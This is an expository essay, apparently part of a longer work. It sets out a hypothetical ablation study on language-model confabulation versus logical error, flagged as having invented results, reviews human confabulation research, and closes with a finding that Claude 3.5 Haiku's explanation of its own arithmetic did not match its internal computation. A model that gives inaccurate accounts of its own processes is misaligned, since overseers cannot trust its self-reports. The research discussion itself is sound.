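Suppose that one company's model guessed on most of the questions it could not answer and another company's guessed on hardly any. If both recalled facts about equally well, the gap would show that missing knowledge does not make guessing unavoidable. It would show very little about mechanisms, because the two models would differ in their data, training and internal structure, and nobody could attribute the gap to a particular component. One developer might simply have rewarded abstention more. The guessing rate also doesn't measure logical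 errors. Even if the more cautious model reasoned worse, comparing the two would require assuming that both have the same arrangement of parts, which was already doubtful for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The more informative comparison is to change one thing in one model and count both kinds of error before and after. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such comparisons in 58 sources for their survey, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. None established, under matched conditions, that an intervention improved reasoning while making a model less reliable about facts. The Llama model that got slightly better at mathematics and much worse at declining questions it could not answer is therefore only suggestive evidence of a dissociation.

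## An ablation study designed to answer the question

A researcher could compare the two failures directly by ablating parts of one model and counting its confabulations and logical errors before and after. The study described here is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It uses 400 factual questions and 400 logic problems to find ablations that remove errors the intact model makes.

### The questions

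Of the 400 factual questions, 300 have answers that the model could have learned, such as the author of a minor novel. The other 100 are about things it cannot have learned. Wu and colleagues used recent news for some of these questions, but they could not rule out that the news was in the training data of models with undisclosed training dates. Questions about invented people and books are safer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa made such questions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) by changing only the name in an ordinary question. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist. Because the rest of the wording is identical, it can't show the model which question is unanswerable.

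Itai and colleagues used their matched pairs to find a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B that raises or lowers abstention. Directions found from matched pairs consistently had larger effects than those found from questions in unrelated datasets.

The logic problems supply every premise and use made-up situations, so the model has nothing to recall. In one problem, five people ran a race. Omar finished right behind Ines, Lena finished right behind Omar, Tomas finished ahead of Ines, and Ruth came last. Who finished third? The answer is Omar. Each answer is a name, as it is for the novels, because the model could get half of any yes-or-no problems right by guessing. Problems whose right answer is "the premises don't settle it" are also unsuitable, because an ablation that only made the model reluctant to commit to an answer would seem to improve its logic.

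The questions in the two sets should also match in length, which the researcher can achieve by adding irrelevant sentences to the factual questions. Both sets should use the same sampling settings and the same limit on written reasoning. Wu and colleagues tuned sampling settings separately for reasoning, which is sensible in a benchmark but would confound this comparison.

Finally, the intact model should make errors equally often on both sets, for example 30% of the time. This mostly avoids ambiguity about whether to compare relative or absolute effects. If an ablation instead cut confabulation from 40% to 20% and logical errors from 10% to 5%, the relative effects would be equal, but the effect on confabulation would be four times as large in percentage points. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial of ultrasound scans for infants'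 hips in which the risk ratios were similar across subgroups (p = 0.14) but the risk differences were not (p < 0.001).

The researcher should choose the questions using one set of answers and then measure the 30% on a fresh set of answers. Otherwise, the model will have gotten some of the chosen questions wrong only by chance, and errors will appear to fall even without ablation.

### Correct, wrong or abstained

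Each answer is scored as correct, wrong or abstained, because accuracy alone can hide large differences in confabulation, such as the one between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

The same problem would arise with an ablation. Here are three ways in which one could reduce confabulation from 30% to 12%:

| Factual questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 55% | 30% | 15% |
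| Ablation improves recall and abstention | 65% | 12% | 23% |
| Ablation makes the model withhold wrong answers only | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Ablation makes the model withhold right and wrong answers | 30% | 12% | 58% |

A researcher who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the second ablation did nothing and that the third damaged recall, but all three would look equally good if the researcher recorded only confabulation.

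Combining the scores into one number doesn't solve this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so a model that abstained from every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models tested. The paper also has a category for partly correct answers, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8. The proposed study would use a rule fixed in advance to count these as "correct" or "wrong".

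It also helps to know which wrong answers the model could have got right. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask each question again in different words, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model has the fact but failed to retrieve it the first time. They reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording corrects, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Labels from about ten rewordings agree well with those from 30. More rewordings can only move a question from "missing" to "retrievable", so the share of missing facts is an upper limit.

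An ablation can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the best possible result in that case is that the model abstains. If the model can retrieve the fact, an ablation might lead it to the right answer, which would suggest that the removed component was interfering with retrieval.

### Why removing errors is the better test

Most ablation experiments damage a model and record what it can no longer do. This is a poor way to find out why an intact model makes mistakes, because damaging a component can cause failures even if that component did not cause the original mistakes.

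Ablation can also cause errors for reasons unrelated to the mechanism being studied. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) includes a preliminary test in which removing one randomly chosen attention head from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its GSM8K score by 45 points. The researchers draw no conclusion from the test, partly because they had not checked whether the model reasoned badly or just stopped writing in the expected format.

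Errors created by damaging a model can still provide evidence about how a capacity is organised. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), damaging different regions of a model's parameters produced different kinds of naming error, and six of the seven kinds appeared in proportions comparable to those of stroke patients. But a region that produces an error when damaged may not be the one that causes the same error in an undamaged model.

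Removing errors is a stricter test because general damage seldom improves a model. If the model names the wrong author but names the right one after an ablation, the ablated component probably contributed to the mistake. The mistake may still have started elsewhere, just as a drug can lower a fever without acting on the infection.

A wrong answer can also become right by luck, so the study needs to count the errors an ablation creates as well as those it removes. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) faces a related problem when it tests whether an intervention suppresses abstention on 100 questions that the model had abstained from. The abstention rate starts at 100% by construction, so any disturbance can only lower it. The researchers therefore compare the intervention's effect with that of a random direction of the same size.

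Ablation can correct only errors that some component actively promotes. If a model never learned to combine five premises, removing components will not give it that ability.

### Finding three lesions

The researcher searches for components using a separate set of questions of the same kinds, and uses the main 800 only for the final test. The first search is for lesion X, which should reduce confabulation but not logical errors. The second is for Y, which should reduce logical errors but not confabulation, and the third is for Z, which should reduce both. All three searches get the same computing time and the same limit on the number of components. Otherwise, the length of the search could make Z easier or harder to find.

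Each lesion needs many matched random lesions as controls, because one or two are not enough. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed seven H-neurons in MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers raised it by 1.8 points, so the control changed accuracy twice as much. With 100 random lesions, the researcher can see how unusual X is.

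The study would also apply X, Y and Z at four strengths, removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the components' contribution. With the intact model and the 100 random lesions, that makes 113 versions of the model and 90,400 answers. Roll and colleagues collected more than that in their study of aphasia.

Two further checks would show whether the measurements work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares a model with itself, and known positive controls, which should produce a difference. Here, the null test would be to run the intact model twice, though *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A simple positive control would be to instruct the model to answer only when certain. If that doesn't change the abstention rate, something is wrong with the scoring.

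### Does X affect one kind of error more than the other?

Suppose that the study gives these results at full strength, with the number of wrong answers in brackets:

| Version | Confabulation | Logical error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30% (120) | 30% (120) |
| Lesion X | 12% (48) | 29% (116) |
| Lesion Y | 29% (116) | 14% (56) |
| Lesion Z | 15% (60) | 16% (64) |

A common mistake is to test each change separately and report that X had a significant effect on confabulation and none on logic, which doesn't test whether the two effects differ. Suppose another lesion reduced confabulation by 6.5 points and logical errors by 5. If we treat the answers as independent, the first drop would be significant (p = 0.04) and the second would not (p = 0.11), but the two effects differ by only 1.5 points. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520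 neuroscience articles, which found this error in about half of those whose design allowed it.

The right approach is to test the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. It is convenient to measure it in log-odds. If a fraction p of the answers are wrong, the log-odds of an error are ln(p / (1 − p)). For lesion X:

- change for confabulation: ln(48/352) − ln(120/280) = −1.992 − (−0.847) = −1.145
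- change for logical error: ln(116/284) − ln(120/280) = −0.895 − (−0.847) = −0.048
- interaction: −1.145 − (−0.048) ≈ −1.10

An interaction of zero would mean that X changed the odds of both errors by the same factor. Here X multiplied the odds of confabulation by 0.32 and the odds of a logical error by 0.95.

If the four groups of answers were independent, the standard error would be the square root of the summed reciprocals of all eight counts, wrong and not wrong:

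SE = √(1/120 + 1/280 + 1/48 + 1/352 + 1/120 + 1/280 + 1/116 + 1/284) ≈ 0.24

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.58 to −0.62, well below zero. The interaction is +0.92 for lesion Y, also with a standard error of about 0.24, and −0.08 for lesion Z, with a standard error of 0.25. Medical researchers use the same calculation to compare two groups of patients. *Interaction Testing and Polygenic Risk Scoring*, for example, applies it to genetic variants in people whose schizophrenia does or does not respond to treatment.

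The four groups are not independent, because the intact and ablated models answer the same questions. A hard question is likely to be hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models' scores on each question, which removes much of the noise from varying question difficulty.

Suppose that X corrected 78 confabulations and created 6 new ones, for a net fall of 72, and that on the logic problems it corrected 10 errors and created 6. The interaction is still −1.10, but a paired analysis reduces the standard error from 0.24 to about 0.15. One simple way to do this analysis is to resample the questions thousands of times, always keeping a question's two answers together, and see how much the interaction varies.

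Rewordings of a question also belong in one group, as do logic problems made from one template. Asking 400 questions in ten ways each produces 4,000 answers that are not independent tests of the model. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

### Showing that an effect is absent

The claim that X spares logic needs its own evidence. Logical errors fell by only one point, which is not a significant change. But *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small to detect one.

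If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the one-point change would be

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 400) ≈ 0.063

or about six points. The true effect could then be anything from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 5.3. X might really remove almost a quarter of all logical errors, which nobody would describe as sparing logic.

An equivalence test deals with this directly. In *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. Suppose the limit is three points, a sixth of X's effect on confabulation. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and X passes both if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within three points of zero.

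Whether X passes depends on how many individual answers changed:

| Analysis of the one-point fall | 90% interval for the change | Within three points? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers treated as independent | −6.3 to +4.3 | No |
| Paired, 10 errors corrected and 6 created | −2.6 to +0.6 | Yes |
| Paired, 40 errors corrected and 36 created | −4.6 to +2.6 | No |

In the last row, X changed the outcome of 76 logic problems, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Even if a larger study confirmed that the average effect was close to zero, it would be misleading to say that X had no effect on reasoning.

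The number of questions needed also depends on how many outcomes change. With an observed fall of one point, an analysis that treats the answers as independent would need about 2,800 logic problems to pass the test. The paired analysis would need about 270 if 4% of the outcomes changed and about 1,300 if 19% did. Asking each question several times would also help. In one of Miller's examples, asking 198 questions ten times each instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

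The researcher must set the three-point limit before seeing the results, because anyone who sets it afterwards can always choose a limit that the data satisfy.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | Separate causes | Common cause | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion X | Reduces only confabulation | No such lesion exists | Reduces only confabulation |
| Lesion Y | Reduces only logical errors | No such lesion exists | Reduces only logical errors |
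| Lesion Z | Can be split into one part like X and another like Y | Reduces both errors, and so does each effective part | Reduces both errors, and some part still does so however finely it is split |
| Graded doses | X and Y each lower one error rate steadily while the other stays flat | Every lesion moves the two error rates along the same curve | X and Y behave as they do under separate causes, but Z lowers both rates even at small doses |
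| Second model family | X and Y again, perhaps in other layers, and any Z can again be split | Only lesions like Z | All three lesions, perhaps with a larger or smaller effect for Z |

The invented results fit partial overlap best. X and Y count against a common cause because each reduces a different type of error without reducing the other. In state-trace terms, X gives a lower rate of one error and a higher rate of the other than Y does, while Z lowers both rates, so no single variable could explain the error rates of all four versions of the model.

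Of the three lesions, only Z can distinguish partial overlap from separate causes, but it is also the easiest to misread because it could mix components like those in X with components like those in Y. Excluding X's and Y's components from the search for Z would not fully prevent this, because Cavus and colleagues found that most H-neurons have close substitutes. The researcher should therefore sort Z's components by which error each reduces on the search questions, then ablate the two halves separately on the test questions. If one half reduced only confabulation and the other only logical errors, Z would be no evidence of overlap. If both halves reduced both errors, overlap would be much more likely.

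If Z passes this test, the results also give a rough idea of how much the two failures share. Ablating Z removed half of the confabulations and 47% of the logical errors. The three scores then show what Z does. If most of the removed errors became abstentions, Z probably affects the decision to answer. If they became correct answers, Z may affect how the model selects from information it already has.

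A direction that controls abstention would be a natural candidate for Z. Itai and colleagues found that the direction for missing knowledge also affected abstention on ambiguous questions and harmful requests. But they didn't test logic problems, so it is unclear whether the same direction would make a model withhold a faulty conclusion.

The graded doses show whether an effect grows steadily as more of a component is removed. They should stay between zero and full removal, because amplifying components can have erratic effects, as Gao and colleagues found with H-neurons.

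A second model family is necessary because one model's arrangement may be an accident of its training. Chen and colleagues found clear roles for attention heads in Qwen3 but not in Llama or Mistral. The same pattern of effects should reappear in the second model, even if the components and layers involved are different. If it doesn't, the answer may differ between models.

### Results that could mislead

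Several results would look like evidence for one of the hypotheses without being so:

- Both error rates fall because the model abstains from nearly everything. This looks like Z, but correct answers fall too. Itai and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when they strengthened abstention, as the model also began to decline questions it could answer.
- Errors fall because the output has become gibberish. A string of repeated words contains no false facts, and a careless grader might score it as an abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal* avoids this by counting invalid outputs as failures. Itai and colleagues flagged every setting in which more than 10% of responses collapsed, which happened often when they intervened in early layers.
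- A lesion shortens the model's written reasoning. This could create logical errors while hardly affecting recall, even if the lesion has nothing to do with logic. Comparing the lengths of the answers would reveal it.
- X spares logic because the logic problems are too hard for any ablation to fix. In that case X would look selective whatever it did. This is why Y is needed, since it shows that logical errors can fall.
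- X reduces errors only on the 100 questions about invented things. It may then affect how the model responds to unfamiliar names, which the logic problems don't test in the same way. The researcher should therefore report the 300 answerable questions separately.

### If no dissociation appears

Suppose that the searches find lesions like Z but none like X or Y. A common cause would explain this, but so would using components too large to separate two neighbouring mechanisms. In that case, repeating the search with smaller components, such as directions instead of whole heads, might reveal the dissociation.

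Redundancy could also hide a dissociation, because if a component that promotes errors has backups, ablating it alone would change nothing. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies three groups of attention heads with different roles in logical reasoning. Ablating all three groups together reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one set of deduction problems and nearly to chance on another. The researchers suggest that when they ablated only one group, the other two partly compensated. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), removing 128 selected heads made no detectable difference to a model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The choice of heads clearly mattered only when the researchers removed 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, with accuracy falling to 28% for the selected heads and 37% for random ones.

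The best way to interpret a failed search is to find out how often it succeeds when a dissociation exists. The researcher could train 20 copies of a small model, each with two separate faults added in known places. One fault would make the copy invent authors, and the other would make it draw a particular invalid inference. The researcher would then run the same search on each copy and count how often it finds both faults.

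If the search succeeded in 18 of the 20 copies, a failure in the real model would be fairly strong evidence of a common cause, because the search would miss separate causes only about 10% of the time. If it also found nothing 95% of the time when there was a common cause, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. If it succeeded in only 4 copies, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and a failed search would provide almost no evidence. Both ratios may be too high, because deliberately added faults are probably easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

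The searches might also find no lesion that removes either kind of error. This result would not count against any of the three hypotheses. It would suggest that the errors come mostly from what the model lacks, such as facts it never learned or inferences it cannot make, which ablation cannot add.

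## What confabulating patients show about self-report

Asking a model why it made a mistake would be far easier than ablating its components to find out. Its answer would be a self-report, which is a statement about why one did something, how confident one is in it, or whether it was correct. Some people with brain damage give self-reports that are sincere and fluent but false, and healthy people seem to do the same in certain experiments.

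### Patient C

Korsakoff's syndrome is a loss of memory far more severe than any accompanying mental impairments. It results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in heavy drinkers. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day and was admitted to a London hospital in the early 2000s. C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week. After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days and had worked with chickens on previous "projects".

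Some of what C said had once been true. He claimed to have been an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held 30 years earlier. But his answers did not consistently fit 1976 or any other single year. He named Margaret Thatcher as Prime Minister and Richard Nixon as President, although Nixon had resigned almost five years before Thatcher took office. He may have produced each answer separately, without checking it against the others.

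C also confabulated more about some topics than others. On a standard set of questions, he confabulated 11 times about episodes in his life and nine times about the present date and place, while two healthy people of his age never confabulated on either topic. He gave two false answers to general knowledge questions, compared with their average of five. He was also slightly better than they were at answering "I don't know" when that was the right response to a question about public facts.

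Confabulation can also follow a ruptured aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened artery wall) of the anterior communicating artery, beneath the frontal lobes. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist in hospital after such a rupture. She was convinced that she worked there and had patients to see, so she repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

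Neurologists usually call a confabulation provoked if a question or memory test elicits it, and spontaneous if the patient volunteers it or acts on it. Some cases are unclear. Kopelman lists patient E, who had frontal damage, as non-confabulating, yet under questioning E made seven false statements about personal facts, as many as patient C.

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, used four categories instead. They studied 29 patients with severe amnesia, though not every patient took every test.

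| Form | What the patient does | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds words that were not on the list when recalling a word list | 9 of 27 (more than the normal number) |
| Momentary | Makes false statements in conversation or in reply to questions | 19 of 19 (at least one) |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on false beliefs and is disoriented | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic | Tells implausible or nonsensical stories | 1 of 29 |

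The ten patients in the third row included five who kept trying to leave for work, and a man who believed he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. The patient in the last row said soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. He made 21 confabulations on a questionnaire but only one intrusion on the word list. Another patient made one confabulation and seven intrusions.

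These two patients form a double dissociation, but they are extreme cases picked from a larger group, and Juola and Plunkett warned about this kind of selection. Across the 17 patients who took both tests, the correlation between intrusions and questionnaire confabulations was only 0.22. That supports a separation, but with so few patients the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.6.

### Amnesia without confabulation

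Confabulation can stop while memory loss continues, which suggests that memory loss alone is not enough to cause it. Kopelman's patient F, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely when she was admitted with the same syndrome as C, but stopped within a month. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115, the same as the estimate for before her illness, but her memory index was still below 50. So people, too, can fail to recall something without making up an answer.

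How many amnesic patients are like F depends on how confabulation is defined. In Nahum and colleagues' group, 19 of the 29 patients did not act on false beliefs, but everyone who took the questionnaire confabulated at least once, four of them exactly once. According to Nahum and colleagues, healthy people normally do not confabulate on it. Kopelman's two controls averaged nine confabulations on an English version, however, so the scoring evidently varies. The safest claim is that patients with severe amnesia differ widely in how much they confabulate and in whether they act on their confabulations.

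This is a single dissociation, so it could be a resource artefact in which confabulation requires more memory damage than amnesia does. But Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, argue that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides are deeply amnesic yet do not confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions. Schnider disagrees, saying that confabulators sometimes have maximal hippocampal damage, but he attributes their confabulation to damage elsewhere. So neither side thinks that memory loss is enough to cause confabulation.

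### Two accounts of what else goes wrong

Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa are the main proponents of the view that confabulation is a failure of strategic retrieval. On their account, remembering involves a search for a memory and then a check that should reject wrong ones. In confabulating patients, the search activates a faulty memory and the check fails to reject it. Nahum and colleagues recount that these patients gave more erroneous details than others when cue words prompted them to describe personal experiences and historical events, and made more errors when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories.

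Schnider thinks that patients like the psychiatrist have a more specific problem. Their memories may be real, but they cannot tell which ones apply to the present. To test this, he shows people a long series of pictures and asks them to point out any that repeat. Up to an hour later he shows the same pictures in a new order and asks only about repeats within the second run. Everything now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer helps. The measure of confusion is

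TCC = (false alarms in run 2 / hits in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 / hits in run 1)

where a hit is a correctly identified repeat and a false alarm is a picture wrongly called a repeat. Someone with 36 hits in each run, 2 false alarms in the first and 20 in the second would score 20/36 − 2/36 = 0.5. Healthy people score below 0.3. In the 2012 study, the ten patients who acted on their confabulations averaged 0.52, and the other amnesic patients averaged 0.18.

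A second task tested whether patients could give up an expectation that was no longer correct. They had to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. After several correct choices, the disk failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. The ten patients stuck with the old face 74% of the time, and the others did so 24% of the time. The psychiatrist similarly kept expecting patients who never came.

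This error rate and delayed recall of a word list together picked out all ten confabulators and correctly classified 89% of the others. Nahum and colleagues fitted the classification rule to these same patients, so it would probably do less well on new ones. The groups also differed in delayed recall, so worse memory may be part of the explanation. The man with the spy stories failed both tasks, though he did not clearly act on his stories.

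Recordings of brain activity suggest that the filter works very early. When healthy people see a picture that is familiar only from the first run, their brain response differs after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the activity associated with recognising it. If Schnider is right that this early response is the filter, people cannot observe it working. A patient whose filter has failed would then have no sign that anything was wrong, which might explain why such patients speak with conviction.

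Each account explains something that the other does not. Retelling a fairy tale doesn't require knowing what day it is, so errors in fairy tales fit faulty retrieval and monitoring better. Acting on an outdated belief for weeks, despite constant evidence against it, fits a faulty filter better. Schnider accepts that his theory covers only confabulations that come from confusion about reality, and that his picture task may predict poorly when patients are chosen by diagnosis instead of matched for severity of amnesia. Some patients in Gilboa's research failed both Schnider's task and one that required telling similar items apart, so the two failures can occur together.

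Dalla Barba and La Corte propose a third account, in which patients mistake habits for single events. A hospital patient who is asked what she did yesterday might say she went to work, because she did that on thousands of other days. This account fits the content of many confabulations well. In the research Dalla Barba and La Corte review, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible.

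An older idea is that patients invent answers to cover embarrassing gaps in memory. Nahum and colleagues tested it by asking about things that do not exist, such as "Princess Lolita". Only five of 25 patients invented any answer. Those who did tended to confabulate more on the main questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69 among the 15 patients who took both tests. But without the man with the spy stories, the correlation in the published scores drops to about 0.3. Most of these patients could admit ignorance about things that do not exist and still be wrong about their own lives, so a test that used only such questions would have missed most of their confabulation.

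### Executive function and reasoning

Many researchers have suspected that confabulation requires both amnesia and poor executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and suppress automatic responses). The evidence is mostly against this for patients who act on their confabulations. The ten such patients in the 2012 study did not differ significantly from 18 other amnesic patients on tests of verbal fluency, drawing varied designs, or naming ink colours while ignoring the printed words. They did differ on trail making, which compares how long people take to join numbers in order with how long they take to alternate between numbers and letters.

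The link looks much stronger for false statements in reply to questions. Among 19 patients, the trail-making score accounted for 70% of the variation in confabulation. The man with the spy stories probably inflates this figure too, since he confabulated the most and took 320 seconds longer on the harder version of the test. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease* cites studies that suggest no relationship between confabulation and executive function in Alzheimer's disease.

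Reasoning is harder to assess, because none of these tests requires patients to draw a conclusion from stated premises. C's IQ was 90, not far below his estimated 101 before the illness, but he completed only one of six categories on a card-sorting test in which he had to work out the rule from feedback. The research on patients therefore separates confabulation from memory loss far better than from faulty reasoning.

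### Split-brain patients

Patients like C are mostly wrong about what happened, while others are wrong about why they did something. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. An experimenter can then show a picture to one hemisphere without the other receiving it. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

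*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known experiment, in which Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. The patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow scene had prompted him to choose the shovel, but it had never reached his left hemisphere, which produced the spoken explanation.

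*A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which experimenters flashed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained that he needed to stretch.

In both cases the action made sense and only the explanation was wrong. One man chose a suitable picture for snow, and the other obeyed a written command. The process that produces an explanation can therefore fail while the process being explained works normally. The explanations were plausible enough that nobody could have rejected them without knowing what the right hemisphere had seen.

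These demonstrations come from single patients with a history of epilepsy who had an unusual operation. *Reason and less* cautions that their confabulations may differ from healthy people's failures to report causes more than they resemble them. Split-brain patients lacked the information because a surgeon had cut the connection between the hemispheres, whereas a healthy person's wrong explanation could also come from forgetting, inattention or politeness.

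### Denial of paralysis

Some stroke patients who are paralysed on one side insist they can move that side. The neurologist Joseph Babinski named the condition anosognosia in 1914 after seeing two such patients. To test for it, an examiner asks about the limb and then asks the patient to use it, for instance by clapping. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, patients who fail to make a movement often still deny the problem or claim they moved.

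*The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke are unaware of it. The great majority know that they are weak, so they can report correctly on a process even though it has failed. The split-brain patients gave wrong reports about processes that still worked. Together, these cases make it hard to argue that a self-report is just a by-product of the process it describes.

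Neglect, or inattention to one side of space, is common after the same strokes but does not seem to fully explain the denial. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* reports that only about half of patients with anosognosia neglect one side of what they see. It also cites dissociations between what patients say and what they intentionally do.

*Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* sets out several other explanations, which differ on where the report goes wrong. Patients may get no sensation that the limb is still. They may feel a phantom movement, and so accurately describe a false experience. Or they may be protecting themselves from terrible news. In support of this last explanation, relatives said that these patients had coped by denial more often than other patients even before the stroke. But the relatives gave these accounts after the stroke, so the patients' current behaviour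 may have influenced them.

Patients may also invent reasons for their failures. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes people who miss every target on the left of a page and say they were tired or the task was boring. It explains that they may also have poor executive function, so the invented reasons need not come from the unawareness itself.

### Stockings and swapped photographs

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, all identical. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

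The result is weaker evidence about any one person than it looks. The effect of position shows up only across the whole group, which no participant could observe, and some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Someone who said the last pair felt softest may have been describing a real impression without knowing that the order had produced it.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got round this in 2005 by making the explanation false in each individual case. As *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes, participants saw 15 pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair and then explained some of their choices while holding the photograph. In three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants didn't point out the swap at the time in 87% of these trials,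 and 70% of the swaps remained undetected even after the experiment, a failure that Johansson and Hall called choice blindness. Some participants gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found no significant differences in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations for real and swapped choices. This suggests that a listener could not easily tell the two kinds of explanation apart, though it doesn't prove that they were equivalent.

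The main objection is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a computer, which then showed the rejected picture as their choice in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84%, with few false alarms. The ten people who had reported no swaps at the time later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

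Those eight were not confabulating by the definition used here, because they knew the choice was not theirs. An experimenter who heard only their explanations would have counted them as blind to their own choices.

Some of the later identifications could be reconstructions, since a participant who remembered both the original choice and the picture shown could work out that they differed. But when the researchers asked, before revealing anything, whether anything about the experiment had been special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed selections. Participants' pupils also widened more after swapped pictures than after correct ones, even when they did not report the swap. A second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, also found that participants detected swaps they did not report.

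Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier studies suggested. That seems right, but it probably doesn't fully explain the 2005 result. Their experiment used more swaps, no sleight of hand and a five-second look at each picture before the explanation, all of which should make a swap easier to notice. In the 2005 experiment, most swaps went undetected even when participants had a chance to mention them at the end.

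### When people get the cause right

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people report the causes of their own behavior accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. *Reason and less* gives examples that fit this view. People can usually explain their card choices in a familiar version of a logic puzzle that asks them to check whether someone has broken a rule. But someone who prefers the better-looking of two equally qualified job candidates will tend to cite qualifications as the reason.

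A person can also give the right reason for a choice without any access to its cause. Anyone who understands the puzzle could guess why someone else chose those cards. If an outsider's guess is as accurate as the participant's report, the participant may be relying on the same common knowledge about how people behave. A correct report is therefore weak evidence of introspection when the cause is easy to guess.

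Reports of less predictable facts are better evidence. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, participants pointed out anywhere from none to all eight of the swaps. When asked afterwards how many they had mentioned, they were off by only 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.15. Someone who had not heard them could hardly have guessed so well, so they clearly remembered something about their own conduct. However, remembering how often one spoke up is easier than knowing why one preferred a photograph.

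A fair test of self-report therefore needs a cause that the experimenter controls and an outsider would not guess. Gazzaniga knew the chicken shed story was false only because he had chosen the snow scene himself.

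## Whether a model's account of its own errors can be used as evidence

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, and they also traced the computation inside the model. The model's explanation described adding the ones to make 15, then saying it "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is the standard school method.

The features active inside the model suggested a different method from the one it described. One set estimated the sum at about 92. In parallel, another set responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and indicated a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95 without carrying a digit. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features at work in the conversation that contained the explanation, so the model had not switched methods there. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text,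 and learned to add through a separate process.

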